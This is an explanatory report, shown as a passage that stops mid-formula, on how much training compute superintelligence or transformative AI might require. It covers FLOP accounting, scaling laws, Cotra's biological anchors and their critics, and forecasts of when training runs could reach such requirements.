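# How much computation superintelligence would take: the estimates, the forecasts and the limits built on them

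## Superintelligence, automated research and the computation they might need

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, in large part by training models with ever more computation. This method has worked for long enough that people now ask how much more computation superintelligence would take. They usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute.

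Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, acknowledges this in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI's proposed worldwide ban on large training runs still needs a threshold, which it sets at 10^24 FLOP.

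Such a number appeals to regulators mostly because a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before training starts. People learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then, MIRI argues, a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Outsiders can also check the developer's figure by monitoring the chips. Forecasters want the number because the computation that goes into the largest models has grown fairly steadily for years, so anyone who knew how much a superintelligence required could estimate when developers would reach that amount.

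### Three different targets

ASI is one of three targets in this literature. Another is an automated AI researcher, an AI that can carry out AI research without human researchers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said it plans to have a true one by March 2028. The third, the target of several older forecasts, is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

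Forecasters and their readers easily confuse these three targets, but a date or a FLOP estimate for one does not apply to the others. Any ASI could do AI research, since AI research is a cognitive task. The least computation that yields an automated researcher therefore cannot exceed the least that yields an ASI by the same methods, and it may be far smaller. Transformative AI has no fixed place in that order because it is defined by its consequences, while the other two are defined by ability. Businesses might remake the economy with many systems, none of which beats the best humans at everything. An automated researcher might work inside one laboratory for a year before it had any detectable effect on economic statistics.

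### Counting the FLOP in a training run

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves in practice. It can be estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, because details of its training leaked. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the news publication Transformer, reports that the run used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so 95 days at full speed would have come to about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put the actual total at 2.1 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of about a third.

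MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10^15 operations per second, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if they always ran at peak speed. At the utilisation reached in GPT-4's training, they would need about six years.

The largest training run known in late 2026 is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, estimates it at almost 10^27 FLOP, which would take a standard laptop some 30 million years. The estimate is consistent with the reported hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both spoke of more than 100,000 processors. If each performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations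 per second, at a utilisation between a third and a half, 100,000 of them would need three to five months for 10^27 FLOP.

An undated summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects such estimates, still lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, but the summary probably predates Astra. The companies publish little about their training, so most of these figures are outsiders' estimates.

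| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | Internazionale |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | Internazionale |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Internazionale |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | about 5 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Internazionale |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
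| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10^27 | Internazionale |

Which computation gets counted is partly a matter of convention. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI explains that it counts the final training run but not the experiments that lead up to it. By that rule, GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5. Including the experiments would probably reverse the order, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

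### The scaling law

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers shape it for particular tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Running the trained model is called inference, and each answer takes further computation.

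Pretraining has a simple yardstick, the loss: a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Lower is better. (Loss is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity, and some sources report it under that name.) In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented how regularly loss falls as developers add computation while keeping the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and the data, the same. The regularity is called a scaling law, and its simplest form is a power law:

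L(C) = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, A a constant and α a small positive exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is close to a straight line. Developers fit the line to a set of small models and extend it to predict a big model's loss before paying to train it. The online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes this as betting a year of cluster time on an extrapolation.

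Two of OpenAI's models give an estimate of α. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reported that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own test text and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-4 took roughly eight times the compute. These figures imply an exponent α of about 0.04, so ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 9 per cent and a hundred times more lowers it by about 17 per cent. The calculation is rough because the compute figures are estimates and OpenAI surely improved its recipe between the two models, so compute alone may have lowered the loss by less.

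A fuller version of the formula adds a constant to the right-hand side for the lowest loss any model could reach. This loss is above zero because text is never wholly predictable, but its value is unknown.

### Why the law does not yield a number for superintelligence

To estimate the FLOP for an ASI from this curve, a forecaster would need to know the loss at which a model becomes superintelligent. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and no one has a reliable way to translate it into what a model can do. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities OpenAI's models would gain at which loss. By his account, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Below a loss of 0.8, models began to produce major results in mathematics and cybersecurity.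 He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Even with OpenAI's full internal record, he does not know what those abilities will be, and superintelligence may be several steps further on.

Researchers have tried to link a model's loss to its abilities. One approach is to estimate how long a model's text would have to remain indistinguishable from a human's before the model could stand in for the human. Another is to look for a correlation between loss, or FLOP, and scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. MIRI points out that the second approach still requires showing that the benchmark matches real work, which is notoriously hard. Forecasters also cannot assume that the same improvement in loss always brings the same gain in ability. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller improvements will correspond to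 larger leaps in intelligence.

Even a perfect conversion from loss to ability would hold for only one training recipe, and developers often change their recipes. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. By one common estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell about threefold each year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If recipes have become three times as efficient over the past year, 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year ago. An estimate of the FLOP needed to train an ASI therefore has to specify the recipe. Some recipes might not produce one with any amount of compute, while a recipe nobody has invented yet might need less than companies already use.

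Recent evidence suggests that the training method matters a great deal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. The models below that figure included some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. He attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has an interest in being seen as efficient, but McCandlish disclosed this even though it gives competitors useful information. If he is right, a company can be at the frontier with a tenth of Astra's training compute.

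Effective compute is a simplification. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that some algorithmic improvements help more as training runs grow, so a gain measured on small models may understate the gain on large ones. Data is also hard to convert into FLOP, because the training tasks that a company pays people to write improve its model but do not act as a multiplier on its compute.

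The remaining difficulty is that pretraining is only part of the work. The scaling law describes pretraining FLOP, while much of the ability of recent models comes from reinforcement learning and from the time they spend reasoning over an answer. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, took this up in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all. His figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show the effect clearly. They set loss beside Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

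| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses but differ widely in ability. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores lower than o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with losses that barely differ and scores that rise from 130 to 140.

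Vladimir Ivanov estimated the rate of this hidden improvement in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that, with the base model's loss held constant, ability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. The confidence interval is wide, from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The timing does not establish the cause, but Kaplan's table makes reinforcement learning a strong candidate.

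How much this weakens the FLOP estimates depends on what reinforcement learning does. Pachocki describes pretraining as creating the intelligence and the later stages as eliciting what is already there. If that is right, pretraining limits how capable a model can become, the gains from post-training will run out, and pretraining FLOP remain the quantity to watch. Redwood Research treats the idea as an open question, and no experiment has settled it. One reader who commented on Redwood's assessment doubted the idea, partly because reinforcement learning produced capable systems before large language models existed, when there was no pretrained ability to elicit.

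Any estimate of the training compute needed for an ASI depends on an assumption about how much computation the system can use once it is running, and that assumption is seldom stated. As Pachocki acknowledges, chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves a model's ability without changing its loss. A model might therefore fall short of the best human mathematicians when it spends a minute on a problem and surpass them when it spends a week, with the same training compute. Companies already shift computation between training and inference. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, described to Transformer a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference, and in 2025 that trade-off did not favour pretraining.

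### From a requirement to a date

"How much?" and "when?" are different questions, and a person can be confident about one while knowing little about the other. To get from a requirement to a date, a forecaster needs the size of today's largest run and a rate of growth:

years = log(requirement ÷ today's largest run) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. Part of that growth cannot continue indefinitely, because longer training runs supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and a run's methods go out of date if it lasts too long. Redwood Research therefore preferred a lower figure of roughly 3.5 for future growth, which it calculated by multiplying the annual growth in spending (a factor of about 2.6) by the annual growth in FLOP per dollar (about 1.35).

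Suppose, for illustration, that an ASI needs 10^30 FLOP with the recipes of late 2026. Astra's run used about 10^27, a thousandth of that. If the computation used in training runs grows 3.5 times a year, developers would reach 10^30 in five and a half years, around the middle of 2032.

The 2032 date assumes that somebody will spend about $190 billion on a single run. MIRI puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at around $1 million, which makes 10^27 FLOP $1 billion and 10^30 FLOP $1 trillion, and cheaper chips would cut the trillion to about $190 billion by 2032. If no one will spend more than $20 billion, the run has to wait until computation is fifty times cheaper than in MIRI's estimate. At 1.35 times cheaper a year, that takes thirteen years, which moves the date to about 2039 with the same requirement. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that limits on investment or on chip factories might slow the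 growth by around 2029.

Better training methods reduce the computation needed. Redwood Research guessed that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 4.5 a year on the tasks that matter. If the computation used also grows 3.5 times a year, effective compute grows about 16 times a year. At that rate, the thousandfold gap would close in two and a half years, with a training run of only about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

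Fast growth also makes forecast dates less sensitive to the size of the requirement. If the requirement were 10^33 FLOP instead of 10^30, a thousand times larger, the date would be only two and a half years later at growth of 16 times a year, and five and a half years later at 3.5 times a year. A forecaster can therefore be unsure of the requirement by a factor of a thousand and still give a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as the growth rate holds. This is why much of the disagreement between forecasters is about growth.

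A company may also decide against a training run that it has enough processors to make. By an estimate that Josh You of Epoch AI gave to Transformer, OpenAI had around 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", given the company's other needs, and expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027. Astra came close to 10^27 FLOP in 2026, but that estimate covers all of its training, and outsiders do not know how much of it went on pretraining, so his forecast may still prove right. Such runs are becoming easier to fit in alongside other work. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

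Another weakness of the formula is that it treats the growth factor as a constant. An AI that could do AI research would speed up the search for better recipes, so a rate measured beforehand would no longer apply. This is the reason to distinguish the automated researcher from the superintelligence. The rate may already be unsteady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation.

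## Estimates taken from the brain and from evolution

The dates worked out so far all assume a requirement, such as 10^30 FLOP. Some forecasters have instead tried to estimate the requirement from the computation behind the human brain, the one system known to be generally intelligent. Ajeya Cotra took this approach furthest in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

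She was forecasting transformative AI, which she pictured as a model able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and then the year when someone could afford it. No single biological comparison was obviously the right one, so she made six and called them anchors.

### How fast the brain computes

Five of the six anchors start from a figure that Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at the foundation, worked out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts.

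Carlsmith put most weight on counting the brain's signals, a method he explains in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He guessed that accounting for learning and slower chemical signals would not push the total out of this range.

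Carlsmith checked the result against programs that already do part of the brain's work. A program that classifies ten images a second, about as fast as people can, uses some 10^10 FLOP per second. He guessed what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computation the program would need to match people fully. Scaling up to the whole brain gave between 10^13 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, though he called both guesses "very made-up". Estimates based on neural networks that imitate the retina were higher, between 10^16 and 10^20, but he trusted them less. Physics sets a loose upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second.

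Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent. His evidence concerns how much computation is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, since a better design might need far fewer. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* defends 10^14 FLOP per second as a conservative upper bound, roughly the speed of one gaming graphics card. A reader objected that the brain's signals are very sparse and that graphics processors run neural circuits in a quite different way.

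By Carlsmith's best guess, a single H100 chip is already fast enough to match the human brain, if one ignores memory and the time it takes to move data, as he did. But the chip also needs the right software, and in machine learning developers get that software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it.

### The lifetime anchor

The shortest route from the brain's speed to a training total treats growing up as a training run. Cotra took 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, as the time a person needs to get from birth to peak productivity:

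10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is only about ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a system for playing the video game StarCraft, in the largest training run of 2019. Training DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 took about four times this amount.

Cotra did not think a developer could match a child's efficiency, so she moved the median up by a factor of a thousand, to 10^27. AI models learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar played for some 10,000 lifetimes. Infants also start with abilities from evolution, such as a feel for faces and physical objects. And when people build something that nature also makes, the cost of manufacture tends to be 1,000 to 100,000 times higher than nature's. She admitted the choice of exactly a thousand was somewhat arbitrary.

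Even after this increase, the lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that a transformative model would need less computation than AlphaStar had used. Cotra found that hard to believe, since rich companies would presumably have built one already. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, by less towards the top of that range. These changes removed about 30 per cent of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28 FLOP. She gave the anchor a weight of 5 per cent.

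### Three neural-network anchors

The anchors that matter most to Cotra's result, with 65 per cent of the weight between them, borrow only the brain's speed and take everything else from machine learning. They share one formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. Because α is about 0.8, this number grows a little more slowly than P. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one useful example.

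Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's figure, to allow for designs cruder than the brain's. She estimated P from existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A model that speaks and reacts at human speed has to process an input between 0.1 and 10 times a second. This gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, which she centred on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

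Cotra was least sure of H. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback on almost every word, so its horizon is about a second. But she thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that standard training methods fell far short of that. Evolution gave animals this ability by selecting over generations that lasted months or years. If developers have to do something similar, each example might take a subjective year. However, people can reward a model for steps that usually lead to success later, long problems can often be broken into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

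She divided the possible horizons into three ranges. The median requirement is 10^31 FLOP for a short horizon (one second to about 17 minutes), 3 × 10^34 for a medium one (up to about 12 days) and 10^38 for a long one (up to 32 years). She thought the medium horizon most likely.

A smaller problem shows the formula at work. Cotra wanted to know why nobody had yet trained a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She took an hour as the horizon and assumed a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second:

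3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

She estimated that this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, for a result of little commercial value. That is enough to explain why nobody had done it, so the absence of such a model was not evidence against her framework.

### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of one to 32 years but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. The median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a network soon, since each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per time step instead of at most 100. She also pointed out that if so few parameters were enough, training a model to learn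 new video games would have cost little more than $2 million, yet researchers had tried without success. She still found the genome a useful hint of how much of a model's training would need long horizons.

For the evolution anchor she added up the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. She took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor, with 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumed that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time:

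10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra thought there was a 90 per cent chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. She argued that machine learning already does far better than a rerun of natural selection would, because AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than the first second of evolution, which had produced nothing like it. But animals evolved in a world that nobody had to simulate. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that simulating a rich enough environment would take far more computation than storing text or running a simple computer game, so 10^41 may not be a safe ceiling.

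### One distribution over many orders of magnitude

Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that it correctly estimates the minimum computation needed. She reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six are too low.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 recipes (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
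| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median. Cotra combined them by multiplying each distribution by its weight and adding the results. The three anchors with the lowest medians carry 35 per cent of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65 per cent, so the median of the combined distribution is near the medium-horizon median. The anchors' medians alone span thirteen orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that a distribution this wide barely reduces the uncertainty that many people in the field already had.

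### Turning the requirement into a date

Cotra projected three trends to estimate when training runs would meet the requirement. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, with spending limited to 1 per cent of the largest country's economic output. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the largest run somebody would pay for meets the requirement, after better algorithms have reduced it.

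The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP shows roughly how this works. Cotra's figure for 2020, at the optimistic end, was about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Ten halvings of the price by 2045 would raise that about a thousandfold, to 10^20, so $300 billion would buy 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Ten halvings of the requirement would reduce it to the same 3 × 10^31, so $300 billion would be enough by around 2045. Cotra's full calculation gives a later date because she made each trend level off eventually and included anchors that require more computation.

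As Epoch AI summarises it, that calculation gives a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the early probabilities were somewhat too high, because obstacles such as regulation might arise, and the late ones too low, because researchers would have had decades to find a more efficient route. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

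### Whether biology is any guide to engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

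Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of general AI depends on the available hardware, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much hardware a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available hardware on a graph, but they know almost nothing about the third factor. He says the brain's computation does not help them estimate it, because engineers will not build intelligence the way biology did, just as the brain's 20 watts would not help them predict the power consumption of the first generally intelligent computer. He also expects such estimates to be too high, because they assume the most computation-heavy method imaginable today and people keep finding methods that need less.

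Yudkowsky objects to Cotra's allowance for better algorithms. If algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, the requirement fell about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so someone with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computation could have matched any AI of 2021. Yudkowsky thinks this is absurd, because the methods of 2006 could barely train a network a few layers deep. He expects general AI to come from a method that "eats computing power in a different way" from the one Cotra imagined. He also recalls Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead, as Cotra did in 2020 by forecasting it for 2050.

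*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that comparing this forecast with earlier failed ones does little to undermine it, and that the anchors are a tool for thinking about AI timelines but do not settle them. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still values the method, which he thinks sets bounds on the date without pinpointing it.

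Reading Cotra's estimate as an upper bound answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism. If engineers find a method that needs less computation than training a brain-sized network, transformative AI comes sooner, which is consistent with an upper bound. But the bound holds only if the method it assumes would eventually work given enough computation, and nobody has shown this for the training methods of 2020. This reading also fits poorly with Cotra's own use of the model, since she went on to quote a median.

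### Whether one or two inputs decide the result

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarizes a criticism by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist: the elaborate model adds little to its assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that given this one, the model is useful because it calculates when developers could afford the computation.

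Nostalgebraist added in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was even shakier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on her other three main inputs, and she based it mostly on one study of image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra and thought her model understated the uncertainty because it treated such inputs as single fixed numbers. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reran the model with his own assumptions and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI.

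The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows how far these inputs can move the date. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on catastrophic risks. Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' answers into it and left the anchors alone:

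| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
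| Resulting median date | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The slower growth in spending delayed the date the most. The comparison is partly unfair because the superforecasters had to forecast the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters' forecast of faster algorithmic progress covered only image recognition, so it doesn't show that they foresaw what happened to language models.

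According to Hadshar, their 2024 forecasts for both the price of computation and the cost of the largest training run had already been overtaken by 2023, based on Epoch AI's estimates. At MIRI's rate of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, training Grok 4 would have cost around $500 million in 2025, which is half of Cotra's figure and fourteen times theirs.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75 per cent. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent. Even so, the superforecasters evidently disagreed with the model's framework as well as its inputs.

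### The forecast after six years

In February 2026, Alexander revisited Cotra's report to find out why a forecast with so many sound assumptions now looked about twenty years too late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 check of a related model against Epoch AI's data. Tom Davidson had built that model in 2023 by extending Cotra's approach to include the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

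Crox found that both forecasters had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, while it had really grown about 10.7 times. The error has two parts:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

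The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. They were close on spending and the price of computation but left out the growing length of training runs. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra based her figure for algorithms on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image-recognition programs published between 2012 and 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, and counted the FLOP each one took. The newest needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

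That rate is equivalent to an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, so the choice of study explains only part of the mistake. Cotra slowed the rate further, to a halving every two to three years, because she thought that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with a clear score and that nobody could yet optimise directly for a transformative model. Her reasoning was sensible, but it led her to adjust the rate in the wrong direction. Later measurements suggest that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even the unadjusted rate would have left effective compute growing about 4.8 times a year, less than half the real rate.

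Small differences in the yearly growth rate add up over a gap this large. GPT-3, the most advanced model when Cotra wrote, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close the gap in about 21 years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 11, by 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

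Alexander considered this a success for the method, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast in 2020 that people in 2026 find reasonable. He also observed that the anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest cancel each other out, and a model with only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. He could not tell whether that was good judgement or luck.

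His test has a weakness, because he compares the corrected forecast of 2030 with what people expect now, and many of them learned to think about the subject from Cotra's report. Neither the forecast date nor the size of the requirement can be checked until transformative AI arrives. Six years of data have tested the growth rate and Cotra's view that progress would come smoothly from more computation and better algorithms. They are much weaker evidence on whether transformative AI takes 10^31 FLOP or 10^38.

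Alexander does rule out the short horizon, arguing that AI systems already complete most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, without having transformed the world. But the figures he cites measure the length of the tasks a model can do after training, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience it needs in each training example. She allowed that a model trained on short examples might learn to handle long tasks. If that has happened, the ability to do long tasks is no evidence against the short horizon.

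GPT-6 Astra's training run of almost 10^27 FLOP partly tests the lifetime anchor. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2026, they improved about 700-fold, and the run was equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about seventy times the lifetime anchor's median, yet world economic growth has not risen tenfold. This supports Cotra's decision to give the anchor little weight, although a model's effect on the economy could lag well behind its training.

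If effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, the largest runs will pass the next two anchors she took most seriously, the short-horizon median around the start of 2028 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. Both dates assume that a developer with the recipes of 2020 could reproduce Astra by using 700 times as much computation, a conversion that Yudkowsky would not accept. Nobody has tried, and at MIRI's rate the attempt would cost about $700 billion.

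## Estimates taken from how well models predict text

The biological anchors base their compute requirement on the brain, and Yudkowsky's main complaint was that engineers will not build intelligence the way biology did. A forecaster can instead start from existing language models and find the loss at which one could replace a scientist. The scaling law can then be used to estimate the FLOP needed to reach that loss. In 2023 two researchers at Epoch AI tried to derive the loss from a thought experiment about a reader who has to tell human text from a model's. In November 2026 OpenAI took a more empirical approach, publishing a record of the loss its models had reached and the abilities that had come with it.

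### The direct approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called their method the direct approach. They imagine a judge who reads a passage written by either a person or a model. If the judge still cannot tell who wrote it after reading as much text as a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers as a scientist does and could replace the scientist in that part of the work.

Loss measures how hard the judge's task is. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its loss on human text is the sum of two quantities:

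loss = H + D

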